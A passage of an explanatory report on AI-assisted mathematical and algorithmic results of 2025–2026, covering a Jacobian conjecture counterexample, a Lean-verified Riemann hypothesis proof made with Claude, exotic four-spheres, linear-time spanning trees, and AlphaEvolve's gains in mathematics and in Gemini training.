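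In one dimension the conjecture is true, because a polynomial with a constant non-zero derivative has the form ax + b. The new counterexamples do not settle the two-dimensional case, which Kraus posed first and which was still open in November 2026, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026). T. T. Moh proved it for polynomials of degree up to 100. Arne Magnus proved in 1955 that a two-dimensional map with constant non-zero Jacobian determinant is invertible if either of its two outputs has prime degree. His theorem rules out x + x²y, the simplest polynomial of the kind van den Essen was looking for, because its degree, 3, is prime.

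### What Alpöge and Claude Fable each did

Alpöge's account is very short. In the announcement he thanked Mathew for asking about the conjecture and Fable "for working during the world cup final". So a person suggested the problem, and the model apparently worked on it for at least part of an afternoon. Saha did not know what prompt Alpöge had used, and thought there must have been some unpublished insight. Van den Essen also could not tell how Alpöge had found the map, and Alpöge did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment.

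The announcement therefore leaves open whether Alpöge suggested a form for the map, how many attempts Fable made, and how many other problems he had tried. The prompt OpenAI published for the unit distance conjecture contained no mathematical hints. Alpöge may not have given Fable any either, but he had the expertise to, since according to Roytburg he had spent a decade using algorithms on problems of this kind. The missing details make the case weaker evidence of what Fable can do without an expert's help, but they don't affect the mathematics, because readers can check the map without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or the model.

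Mathematicians also disagree about how important the result is. Saha called it probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had so far played a significant role. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, thinks a single counterexample matters much less than a proof would have. In his view, it mostly shows that there are a lot of polynomials, whereas Smale had chosen the problem hoping its solution would teach mathematicians something. Blumberg's objection applies to the formula as Alpöge posted it, but within four days Tao, Gallagher and Speyer had explained the formula and found a whole family of related ones.

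## The Riemann hypothesis, exotic four-dimensional spheres and minimum spanning trees

Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is three lines long. Three results from November and December 2026 needed much longer arguments: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the construction of exotic four-dimensional spheres, and a faster method for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the least total weight. When it appeared, the Riemann proof was too long for anyone to read in full. Computers checked it within a day, and mathematicians then began to work out how it proves the hypothesis.

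### Zeros and primes

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the prime numbers through the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but the function has exactly one smooth extension to every other complex number except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. According to the Riemann hypothesis, this real part is always 1/2, which would put these zeros on one vertical line in the complex plane, called the critical line. The first of these zeros is near 1/2 + 14.13i.

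The sum is connected to the primes because it equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for every prime p. About one in every ln x whole numbers near x is prime, and adding up this density gives an estimate of the number of primes below x. For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 130 higher than the true number, 78,498. The zeros determine this error, because a zero with real part β adds a wave to it that grows roughly like x^β. Any zeros off the line come in pairs, with real parts β and 1 − β, so one of each pair would lie to the right of the line and cause larger errors. If the hypothesis is true, the error never exceeds a constant times √x ln x.

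### Claude's partial result in August

Claude had already produced a weaker result about the zeros. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of the model had raised the known lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The evaluation group METR mentioned a "Riemann result" by Claude in a note published that month. METR almost certainly meant this bound, as the proof of the full hypothesis came three months later. Even a proof that the share is 100% would not settle the hypothesis, because a share is a long-run average that can reach 100% despite exceptions, and the hypothesis allows none.

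Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks on known zeros and refereed one another's work. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

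Claude's proof describes the zeros with a quadratic form, an expression like x² + 4xy − y² in which every term has degree two. Zeros on the line make the form positive in some directions, and zeros off the line make it negative in others. Claude then used an inequality that limits the number of directions in terms of two averages. In the simplest inequality of this type, a list of numbers with sum S and sum of squares Q has at least S²/Q non-zero entries. The averages in the proof can be calculated from the primes, without knowing where the zeros are.

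The ingredients already existed, as they largely had for the unit distance conjecture. Hugh Montgomery introduced the main technique in 1973 but had to assume the Riemann hypothesis, and several mathematicians had recently removed that assumption. Claude combined their work with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) has since proved the same bound from Bombieri's paper and one by Murty and Zaharescu. Ye asks whether someone could have found the bound 26 years before Claude.

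Ye writes that Alpöge and Ralph Furman obtained the result using Claude. But the original paper names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. According to the paper, Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Alpöge and Furman studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it.

### The proof in November

Anthropic did not expect the August techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof based on different mathematics. He posted a four-page note and a Lean proof, which he had developed with an internal version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function such as 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which mathematicians use to study primes that leave a given remainder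 when divided by a fixed number.

According to the summary of the note's timeline in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge began serious work on 6 October, tried various approaches, and found the decisive combination of methods on 15 November. The extension to L-functions followed the next day. OpenAI had announced on 6 October that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that the real parts of the zeros are all below some fixed number smaller than 1. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

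Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* outlines Michael Rubinstein's 15-step explanation of the basic argument. Rubinstein is at the University of Waterloo. The argument connects the primes with elliptic curves, such as y² = x³ − x. Replacing x by −x and y by iy in this curve's equation gives the same equation, an unusual extra symmetry called complex multiplication. The argument also uses theta functions, such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, whose exponents are the square numbers.

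One of the central ideas is that the size of a non-zero whole number limits how divisible it can be. For example, a non-zero number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ must be at least 2¹⁰⁰ in size. The proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. Together, these two properties lead to estimates involving the exponent 1/2, the same exponent as in the √x of the error bound.

Alpöge steered the work, but Claude supplied some of the mathematics. The argument uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that use theta functions to turn one highly symmetric function into another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives an example from the note, Claude's suggestion to make the chain √X steps long. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not mastered some of the mathematics in the proof, in particular higher-rank automorphic forms.

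Alpöge contributed much more than Sumner had in August. He has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton and said after graduating from Harvard in 2014 that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He spent about six weeks on this attempt. The case is therefore strong evidence of what an expert can do with Claude, but weaker evidence of what someone like Sumner can do with it.

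Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and in October Tao had suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced the draft a few hours after Alpöge's proof, and mathematicians were still working through it. If the draft is correct, one person proved the theorem at about the same time as Alpöge and Claude.

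### What a check in Lean guarantees

Alpöge's proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files. Lean checks such code with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules. Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean* that this design suits AI well. Language models can write convincing arguments that contain a hidden mistake, and the kernel rejects them.

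If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as stated in the code follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. But that theorem might not be the intended one, and the code might include an extra axiom that assumes part of the answer.

The people who develop Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, examined all these possibilities and announced on 21 November that the proof was correct. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their joint statement. Alpöge had used the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib instead of writing his own. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes that version, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In this version, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for s = 1 looks odd because the zeta function has no value there, but functions in Lean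 need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. Only someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics can judge whether a detail like that is harmless.

The two communities put this statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the proof's five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

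To guard against bugs, Sutherland also ran the proof through other checkers. One, nanoda, is written in a different programming language and accepted the proof in under 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes and comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Separately written checkers are unlikely to share the same bug, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

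On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math extended Alpöge's method to the zeta functions of certain number fields. Its Lean proof assumes three published theorems as extra axioms. The computer has checked the rest of the proof, but people still have to check that the axioms match the published theorems.

### Making the proof readable

Before AI, mathematicians wrote proofs in Lean slowly. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich describes how software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend helped formalise the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. According to Understanding AI, Alpöge's 17 million lines are probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

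A proof of that length can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. The Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" that the problem was solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no person yet fully understood it. Abhishek Saha explains in HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* that mathematicians who understand a proof can extend it, make new conjectures and perhaps start new areas of mathematics. He expected that they could shorten this one to fewer than 10,000 pages, and possibly fewer than 1,000.

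Five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, working with Claude, published a 76,000-line version of the proof, 99.6% shorter than the original. They also wrote a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Others turned the code into ordinary mathematical prose. Bartosz Naskręcki's version is 1,155 pages long, and another is 1,687 pages. According to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, a team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević also produced a prose version within days, using its own AI platform, Aleph, and gave the proof a clearer logical structure.

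AI therefore did much of the work of both finding and explaining the proof. A prose explanation is not formally verified as the Lean code is, so a reader can be certain that the theorem is true and still be misled about why. However, Axiom Math extended the method in only nine days, so evidently someone can build on a proof before mathematicians understand every part of it.

OpenAI has tried to organise this work in advance. Mathematicians criticised the company in September for releasing hundreds of manuscripts without academic review. When it announced three more major results in October, it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*.

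The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Before it considers an award, the solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not yet decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize.

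### Spheres that are continuously but not smoothly the same

On 4 December OpenAI published six papers by an internal model that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An ordinary sphere is two-dimensional, because two numbers, such as latitude and longitude, fix a position on its surface. The four-dimensional sphere, S⁴, is the set of points in five-dimensional space at distance 1 from the centre:

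x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² + x₅² = 1.

Topologists treat two spaces as the same if some map matches their points one to one and is continuous in both directions. Such a map can stretch and bend a space but not tear it. A stricter definition also requires the map to be smooth in both directions, meaning that one can differentiate it any number of times. The map from x to x³ matches the number line with itself and is smooth, but it fails the stricter definition because its inverse, the cube root, has an infinite slope at zero. The line is still smoothly the same as itself, since the map from x to x is smooth in both directions. An exotic sphere can be matched continuously with the ordinary sphere, but no such matching is smooth in both directions.

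John Milnor discovered exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956. None exist in one, two or three dimensions. Grigori Perelman's theorem of 2002–2003 concerns a different question, how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere by its topology. Michael Freedman answered the continuous version of that question for four dimensions in 1982, but nobody knew whether four-dimensional exotic spheres existed. The smooth conjecture was that they do not.

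Freedman's theorem makes half of a disproof easier by reducing the question of whether a space is continuously the same as S⁴ to a few algebraic checks. The hard part is showing that no smooth matching exists. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) recounts that for decades mathematicians built promising candidates that turned out to be the ordinary sphere.

The model's 177-page main paper builds an infinite family of spaces from pieces based on pairs of knots. It distinguishes them from S⁴ using Khovanov homology, which Mikhail Khovanov invented in the 1990s to tell knots apart. Scott Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had extended this method to surfaces inside four-dimensional spaces. In their theory of skein lasagna modules, one can add surfaces and multiply them by numbers, and rules from Khovanov homology determine when two combinations are equal.

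Every surface in S⁴ misses at least one point, so it fits inside a four-dimensional ball, where the rules reduce it to a multiple of the empty surface. The module of S⁴ therefore has dimension one. Each of the new spaces contains a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, that the rules do not reduce in this way. The paper considers one pair of parallel copies of the torus with opposite orientations, then two pairs, then three, and so on. It proves that no member of this sequence is a linear combination of the others, so the module has infinite dimension. A smooth matching between S⁴ and one of the new spaces would preserve the dimension, because it would carry the surfaces of one to those of the other, so no such matching exists. A continuous matching does not have to preserve the dimension, because it can crumple a smooth surface into one to which the rules do not apply.

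Stanford mathematician Ciprian Manolescu had asked whether this theory could detect exotic structures on closed spaces such as spheres. The proof relies partly on his work, and he said he was excited by its new ideas, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026). According to the same report, which cites *Nature*, Alpöge had obtained similar results at Anthropic but decided not to publish them.

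OpenAI also published a Lean proof that follows a different route from the main paper. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* reports that the Lean proof uses counts of non-abelian monopoles, solutions of certain equations from physics, to rule out a smooth matching with S⁴. OpenAI did not run the Lean check when it added the files to its public collection. But a separate build report records that Lean accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

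The Lean proof shows that at least one exotic four-dimensional sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six papers, about 465 pages in all, prove more, including that there are infinitely many exotic spheres and that removing a small ball from one of the new spaces leaves an exotic ball that does not fit smoothly inside S⁴. The Lean proof does not cover these results, so specialists have to check them by reading the papers, which Wedrich said they had only just begun to do.

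As with the Riemann hypothesis, people have to confirm that the Lean theorem is the intended one. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) began on 5 December by comparing the theorem with the usual form of the conjecture and looking for hidden assumptions.

### The cheapest way to connect a network

The spanning tree problem is much easier to state. Suppose an engineer wants to connect four towns, A, B, C and D, and the possible cables cost 1 for AB, 2 for BC, 3 for AC, 4 for CD and 5 for BD. The cheapest network that connects them all, called a minimum spanning tree, consists of AB, BC and CD and costs 7. The engineer can find it by considering the cables from cheapest to most expensive and adding each one unless it would close a loop, as AC would here.

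An algorithm's speed on large networks depends on how its number of steps grows with m, the number of possible cables. Sorting the cables by cost already takes about m log m steps. Every method needs at least about m steps, because it has to look at every cable. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan reached this limit with a randomized algorithm. It picks about half the cables at random and finds the cheapest network among them. It then discards every cable that costs more than each cable on the path joining its two ends in that network. On average, only about two cables per town remain.

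Nobody yet knew whether an algorithm could be as fast without random choices. Bernard Chazelle came close in 2000 with an algorithm whose number of steps exceeds m by a factor that grows very slowly and is at most 4 for any network anyone could build. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song settled the question with a deterministic algorithm whose number of steps is proportional to m.

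Their result will hardly make computers faster in practice, but it may settle how fast an older algorithm is. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that, up to a constant factor, it is as fast as any deterministic method that only compares costs. They could not determine its running time. If the new algorithm also only compares costs, then Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm has always run in linear time, although no one had been able to prove it.

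Khanna, Putterman and Song were unusually explicit about who did what. In their account, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three authors verified, simplified and clarified the argument before releasing it, whereas that work on the Riemann hypothesis began only after the proof was public. Other computer scientists therefore received an ordinary paper that its authors could explain.

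Aaronson says that using AI in this way has become standard in theoretical computer science, and that he has quickly got used to it. In the same month, Yupan Liu published an AI-assisted proof about quantum interactive proofs, in which someone with a quantum computer checks the answers of a more powerful but untrusted machine. Liu showed that two messages are enough to check the answer to any problem that an ordinary computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Aaronson thought it would have been one of the top results of 2025, but he had almost forgotten it a few days after it appeared.

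## AlphaEvolve: one search method applied to mathematics and to training Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, produced new mathematics and also sped up the training of Gemini, the company's family of language models. None of the proofs and counterexamples described so far made AI models faster to train. AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by trial and error, so it works only on problems where a computer can score each attempt.

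### The evolutionary loop

To use AlphaEvolve, a person first supplies a starting program and a scorer (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The starting program can be very crude, and markers show which parts AlphaEvolve may change. The scorer is code that takes a candidate solution and returns one or more numbers. If the task is to pack several hexagons into the smallest larger hexagon, the scorer checks that none of them overlap and measures the outer hexagon. The person can also add equations, research papers or advice.

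AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps, often thousands of times:

1. It picks a program from its database, with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt together with their scores.
2. A language model proposes an edit: a piece of the code to find and a new piece to replace it.
3. The system applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it.
4. The new program and its score go into the database, and the promising ones seed later rounds.

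In 2025 two models shared the second step. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many suggestions quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones. Many suggestions from a language model are wrong, but they do little harm because they get low scores. To save computing, AlphaEvolve runs easy tests on new programs first and runs the more compute-intensive tests only on those that pass. The database also keeps some variety, because a search that always edits the current best program can get stuck.

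FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system from 2023, could change only a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, is sceptical of much else about AlphaEvolve, but calls the drop in suggestions remarkable and unexpected in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025).

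### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices (tables of numbers) takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven and some extra additions. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 56 years nobody found a method that needed fewer than 49, worked for ordinary numbers, and could be reused on blocks in this way. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48, for matrices of complex numbers.

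It did so indirectly, by improving a search program. A method with r multiplications corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of r simple pieces. The starting program looked for such pieces by gradual adjustment, much as an optimiser adjusts a language model's parameters. AlphaEvolve rewrote it in 15 successive edits, which changed the optimiser, added random noise to widen the search, and added a penalty that pulled the numbers towards whole and half values. The scorer then rounded the numbers to those values, which makes the final method exact, so anyone can check it by multiplying out. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known method for 13 of the other matrix sizes Novikov and colleagues tried.

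The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes six levels of 4 × 4 blocks, and (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88, so the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. A real chip also spends time on additions and moving data, so this does not make it 12% faster. For enormous n × n matrices, much better methods exist in theory. The number of steps grows like n^2.79 with AlphaEvolve's method and like n^2.37 with the best known method, which people found.

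Davis also doubted that the method would help with real numbers, which most applications use. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the 48 complex multiplications could become as many as 144 real ones. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that an independent paper has since confirmed a 48-multiplication method with rational coefficients, which removes the need for complex numbers.

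### More than 50 other problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where the goal is to find an object that is as large, small or dense as possible. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20% and fell short on about 5%. Some of the results it matched may already be the best possible.

Most of the improvements were small. One was to the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593, although the true number could be as high as 868. Another improvement was to Erdős's minimum overlap problem, in which the whole numbers from 1 to 2n are split into two equal groups. For each k, one counts the pairs,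 with one number from each group, that differ by k. The goal is to find how small the largest count can be, as a fraction of n. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known upper bound from about 0.380927 to 0.380924.

Davis counts 13 improved problems, seven of them in elementary geometry. He points out that Google DeepMind did not publish the list of problems where AlphaEvolve failed to set a record, or how much human time and computing each attempt took. He finds the earlier work on kissing numbers more interesting because it produced its records as part of a wider mathematical study.

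Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Jordan Ellenberg had suggested problems and advised on how to pose them. Tao and Gómez-Serrano then joined Google DeepMind researchers on a larger study of 67 problems, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve again rediscovered the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. For some problems, it also found a general formula from a few worked examples. Tao later described the system as a quick way to test a proposed inequality for counterexamples before trying to prove it. That role is more modest than disproving the unit distance conjecture, as another model did.

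In March 2026 AlphaEvolve raised the lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers by one each, according to Znews' *Google gây sốc*. The Ramsey number R(3,13) is the smallest number of people that guarantees either three who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers. Its lower bound rose from 60 to 61, so AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 60 people with neither group. The old bounds had stood for six to 20 years.

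Reports differ on how much expert help AlphaEvolve needs. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes an AlphaEvolve paper as saying that the system works "without requiring extensive expert supervision for each new problem". But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, found that experts spent many months working out what to ask for, because they discovered hidden constraints only when they saw the first results. Both can be true, because Tao and his colleagues could often reuse a similar scorer across many problems, whereas a scientist with a messier problem may have to invent one.

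The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### A faster kernel for training Gemini

AlphaEvolve's best-known effect on AI training also involved matrix multiplication, but not the 48-multiplication method. On TPUs, Google's AI chips, the kernel that multiplies large matrices first cuts the matrices into tiles. Larger tiles let the chip use each loaded number more times, but tiles that are too large do not fit in the fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. Engineers can search for it again whenever the shape changes, which interrupts their work, or write a rule that chooses the size, which requires deep knowledge of the chip.

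Google's engineers already had a rule for choosing tiles, and AlphaEvolve improved it, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on real TPUs. The team collected matrix shapes that came up in practice, used half of them during the search and kept the other half to test whether the new rule worked more generally. The choice of tiles affects only how the chip organises the calculation, so a bad rule could slow the kernel down but not change what it computes.

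The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google put the rule into use. Novikov and colleagues report that the work took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering, though Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the usual time as weeks.

Why did a 23% gain shrink to 1%? Amdahl's law allows a rough estimate of how much of the training time the kernel took. Call that share p. If "23% faster" means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time falls to 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of what it was. The total saving is then

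p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187p = 0.01,

so p is about 5.3%. If it means that the running time itself fell by 23%, then 0.23p = 0.01 and p is about 4.3%. The kernel therefore took roughly 4 to 5% of training time. The estimate is rough because Google rounded the saving to a whole per cent and because the 23% is an average over many matrix shapes, some of which may matter more in training than others.

By the same calculation, even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only 4 to 5%. Larger savings would have to come from the other 95% of training time, by speeding up many more kernels or reducing the number of training steps.

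### Data centres, attention and chips

An early version of AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to the machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that scores each available machine for a given job. If the job would use a fraction c of the machine's free processing power and a fraction m of its free memory, the score is

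−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

If the job would use 20% of a machine's processing power and 20% of its memory, that machine scores −2.4. If it would use 10% of the processing power and 40% of the memory, the machine scores −4.75. The job therefore goes to the first machine, where it leaves the two resources in balance. The team developed the formula in a simulator and tested it on more recent data before using it everywhere. On average, it recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.

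This gain may matter as much to AI research as the faster kernel does, because researchers compete with Google's other services for computing power. Google preferred the formula to a neural network trained for the same job partly because the formula is short enough for engineers to read and correct.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention by 32%, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs by 15%. FlashAttention is a widely used kernel for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the others. This was a harder test in one respect, because AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised and that people rarely change by hand. The system compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The code was for running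 a finished model on GPUs, so the speedup did not shorten Gemini's training.

AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Google's ordinary design software later independently found the same unnecessary bits, so the change probably did not improve the chip, though it showed that AlphaEvolve could contribute to chip design.

### What Google has reported for 2026

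A year after the first announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the system had found better rules for deciding what data to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), a task that had previously taken people months. It had also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The report gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

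The largest training gains in the report come from outside Google. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, used AlphaEvolve to train and run its models of the forces between atoms about four times faster. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, the type of network used in language models, and also improved the model's quality. Google does not say how well either company had tuned its training beforehand, which matters when comparing these gains with Gemini's 1%. A company that trains models as a sideline probably leaves more room for improvement than the engineers who write kernels for Gemini. More such comparisons may follow, because Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026).

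Google has since combined this kind of search with computer-checked proofs. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (November 2026) describes teams of agents that improve algorithms for quantum computers. Sergey Shirobokov, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, wrote it with two colleagues. According to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026), the agents ran on Gemini 4, made some operations up to 290 times more efficient and used Lean to prove the algorithms correct.

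### TTT-Discover and autoresearch

The language models inside AlphaEvolve do not learn from their attempts; only the prompts change. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), presented a method, TTT-Discover, that keeps training the model while it works on a single problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a high average score, but a record needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore maximises the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is an attempt's score and β sets how strongly the best attempts count. Suppose one approach always scores 0.5, while another scores 1 once in ten tries and 0 otherwise. The first has the better average, but with β = 10 it gets a value of 5 and the second gets about 7.7, so training favours the riskier approach. A run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500, using a freely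 available OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. It set records on almost all the problems the team tried, including these five:

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| Kernel on an A100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 4,531 | none | 2,198 |
| Same kernel on an H100, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 1,161 |
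| AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | none | 0.71 |

The human results are strong baselines because they come from published papers and the best entries in open competitions, but the humans and the AI did not have equal budgets. The AtCoder programmers had to submit their work during the contest, while TTT-Discover worked on the problem afterwards and won by only about 0.01%. The kernel gains are much larger, especially on the older A100 chip. Because the method is cheap, METR finds it puzzling that progress on public optimisation records had not clearly sped up by August.

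Autoresearch, the agent that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, works directly on training a language model. In its first two days it ran about 700 experiments on a small version of his Nanochat model and found about 20 changes that helped, according to Fortune (2026). Among other changes, the agent chose better starting values and widened the span of text that the model's attention covers. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the changes carried over from a model with 12 layers to one with 24, where they cut training time by 11%. Further work brought the total improvement on Karpathy's own tuning to 18%. A single agent may soon stop finding improvements, though. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) gave a team of agents the same task and the same underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a loss that autoresearch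 reached in 65. Starting from one of the team's best programs, autoresearch found no further improvement in 100 experiments, while the team found seven.

### A small feedback loop

In AlphaEvolve, Gemini models wrote the edits that produced the tiling rule, which now speeds up the training of later Gemini models. Those models can in turn run AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues found works better with stronger language models. Before AlphaEvolve, this kind of feedback loop was mostly hypothetical. It is recursive self-improvement in the weak sense, and it has a measured effect, unlike much of what is called recursive self-improvement.

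The effect is small, however. A training run of 100 days would now take 99. If each new generation of Gemini found another 1%, it would take 69 generations to halve the training time. The new rule also shortens training without making the model more capable, so Gemini becomes better at running AlphaEvolve only if Google uses the saved computing time for more training or more experiments. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each round of the loop takes months. They suggest training future models on what AlphaEvolve has learned, which would improve the models directly, but in 2025 this was only a proposal. For now, the engineering time saved may matter more than the 1%, because people who no longer spend months on one kernel can work on something else.

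People also made the search possible. They noticed that this kernel was worth speeding up, chose its running time as the score and decided to use the result in training. A kernel's running time takes little computing to measure and is hard to misread. A whole new model is much harder to score, because fully testing each idea would require another large training run. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing per candidate, far less than such a run needs. Autoresearch avoided this problem by testing its ideas on a small model, but Karpathy still had to check that they worked on a larger one.

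## Anthropic's training-speed test: from 3 times faster to 52 times

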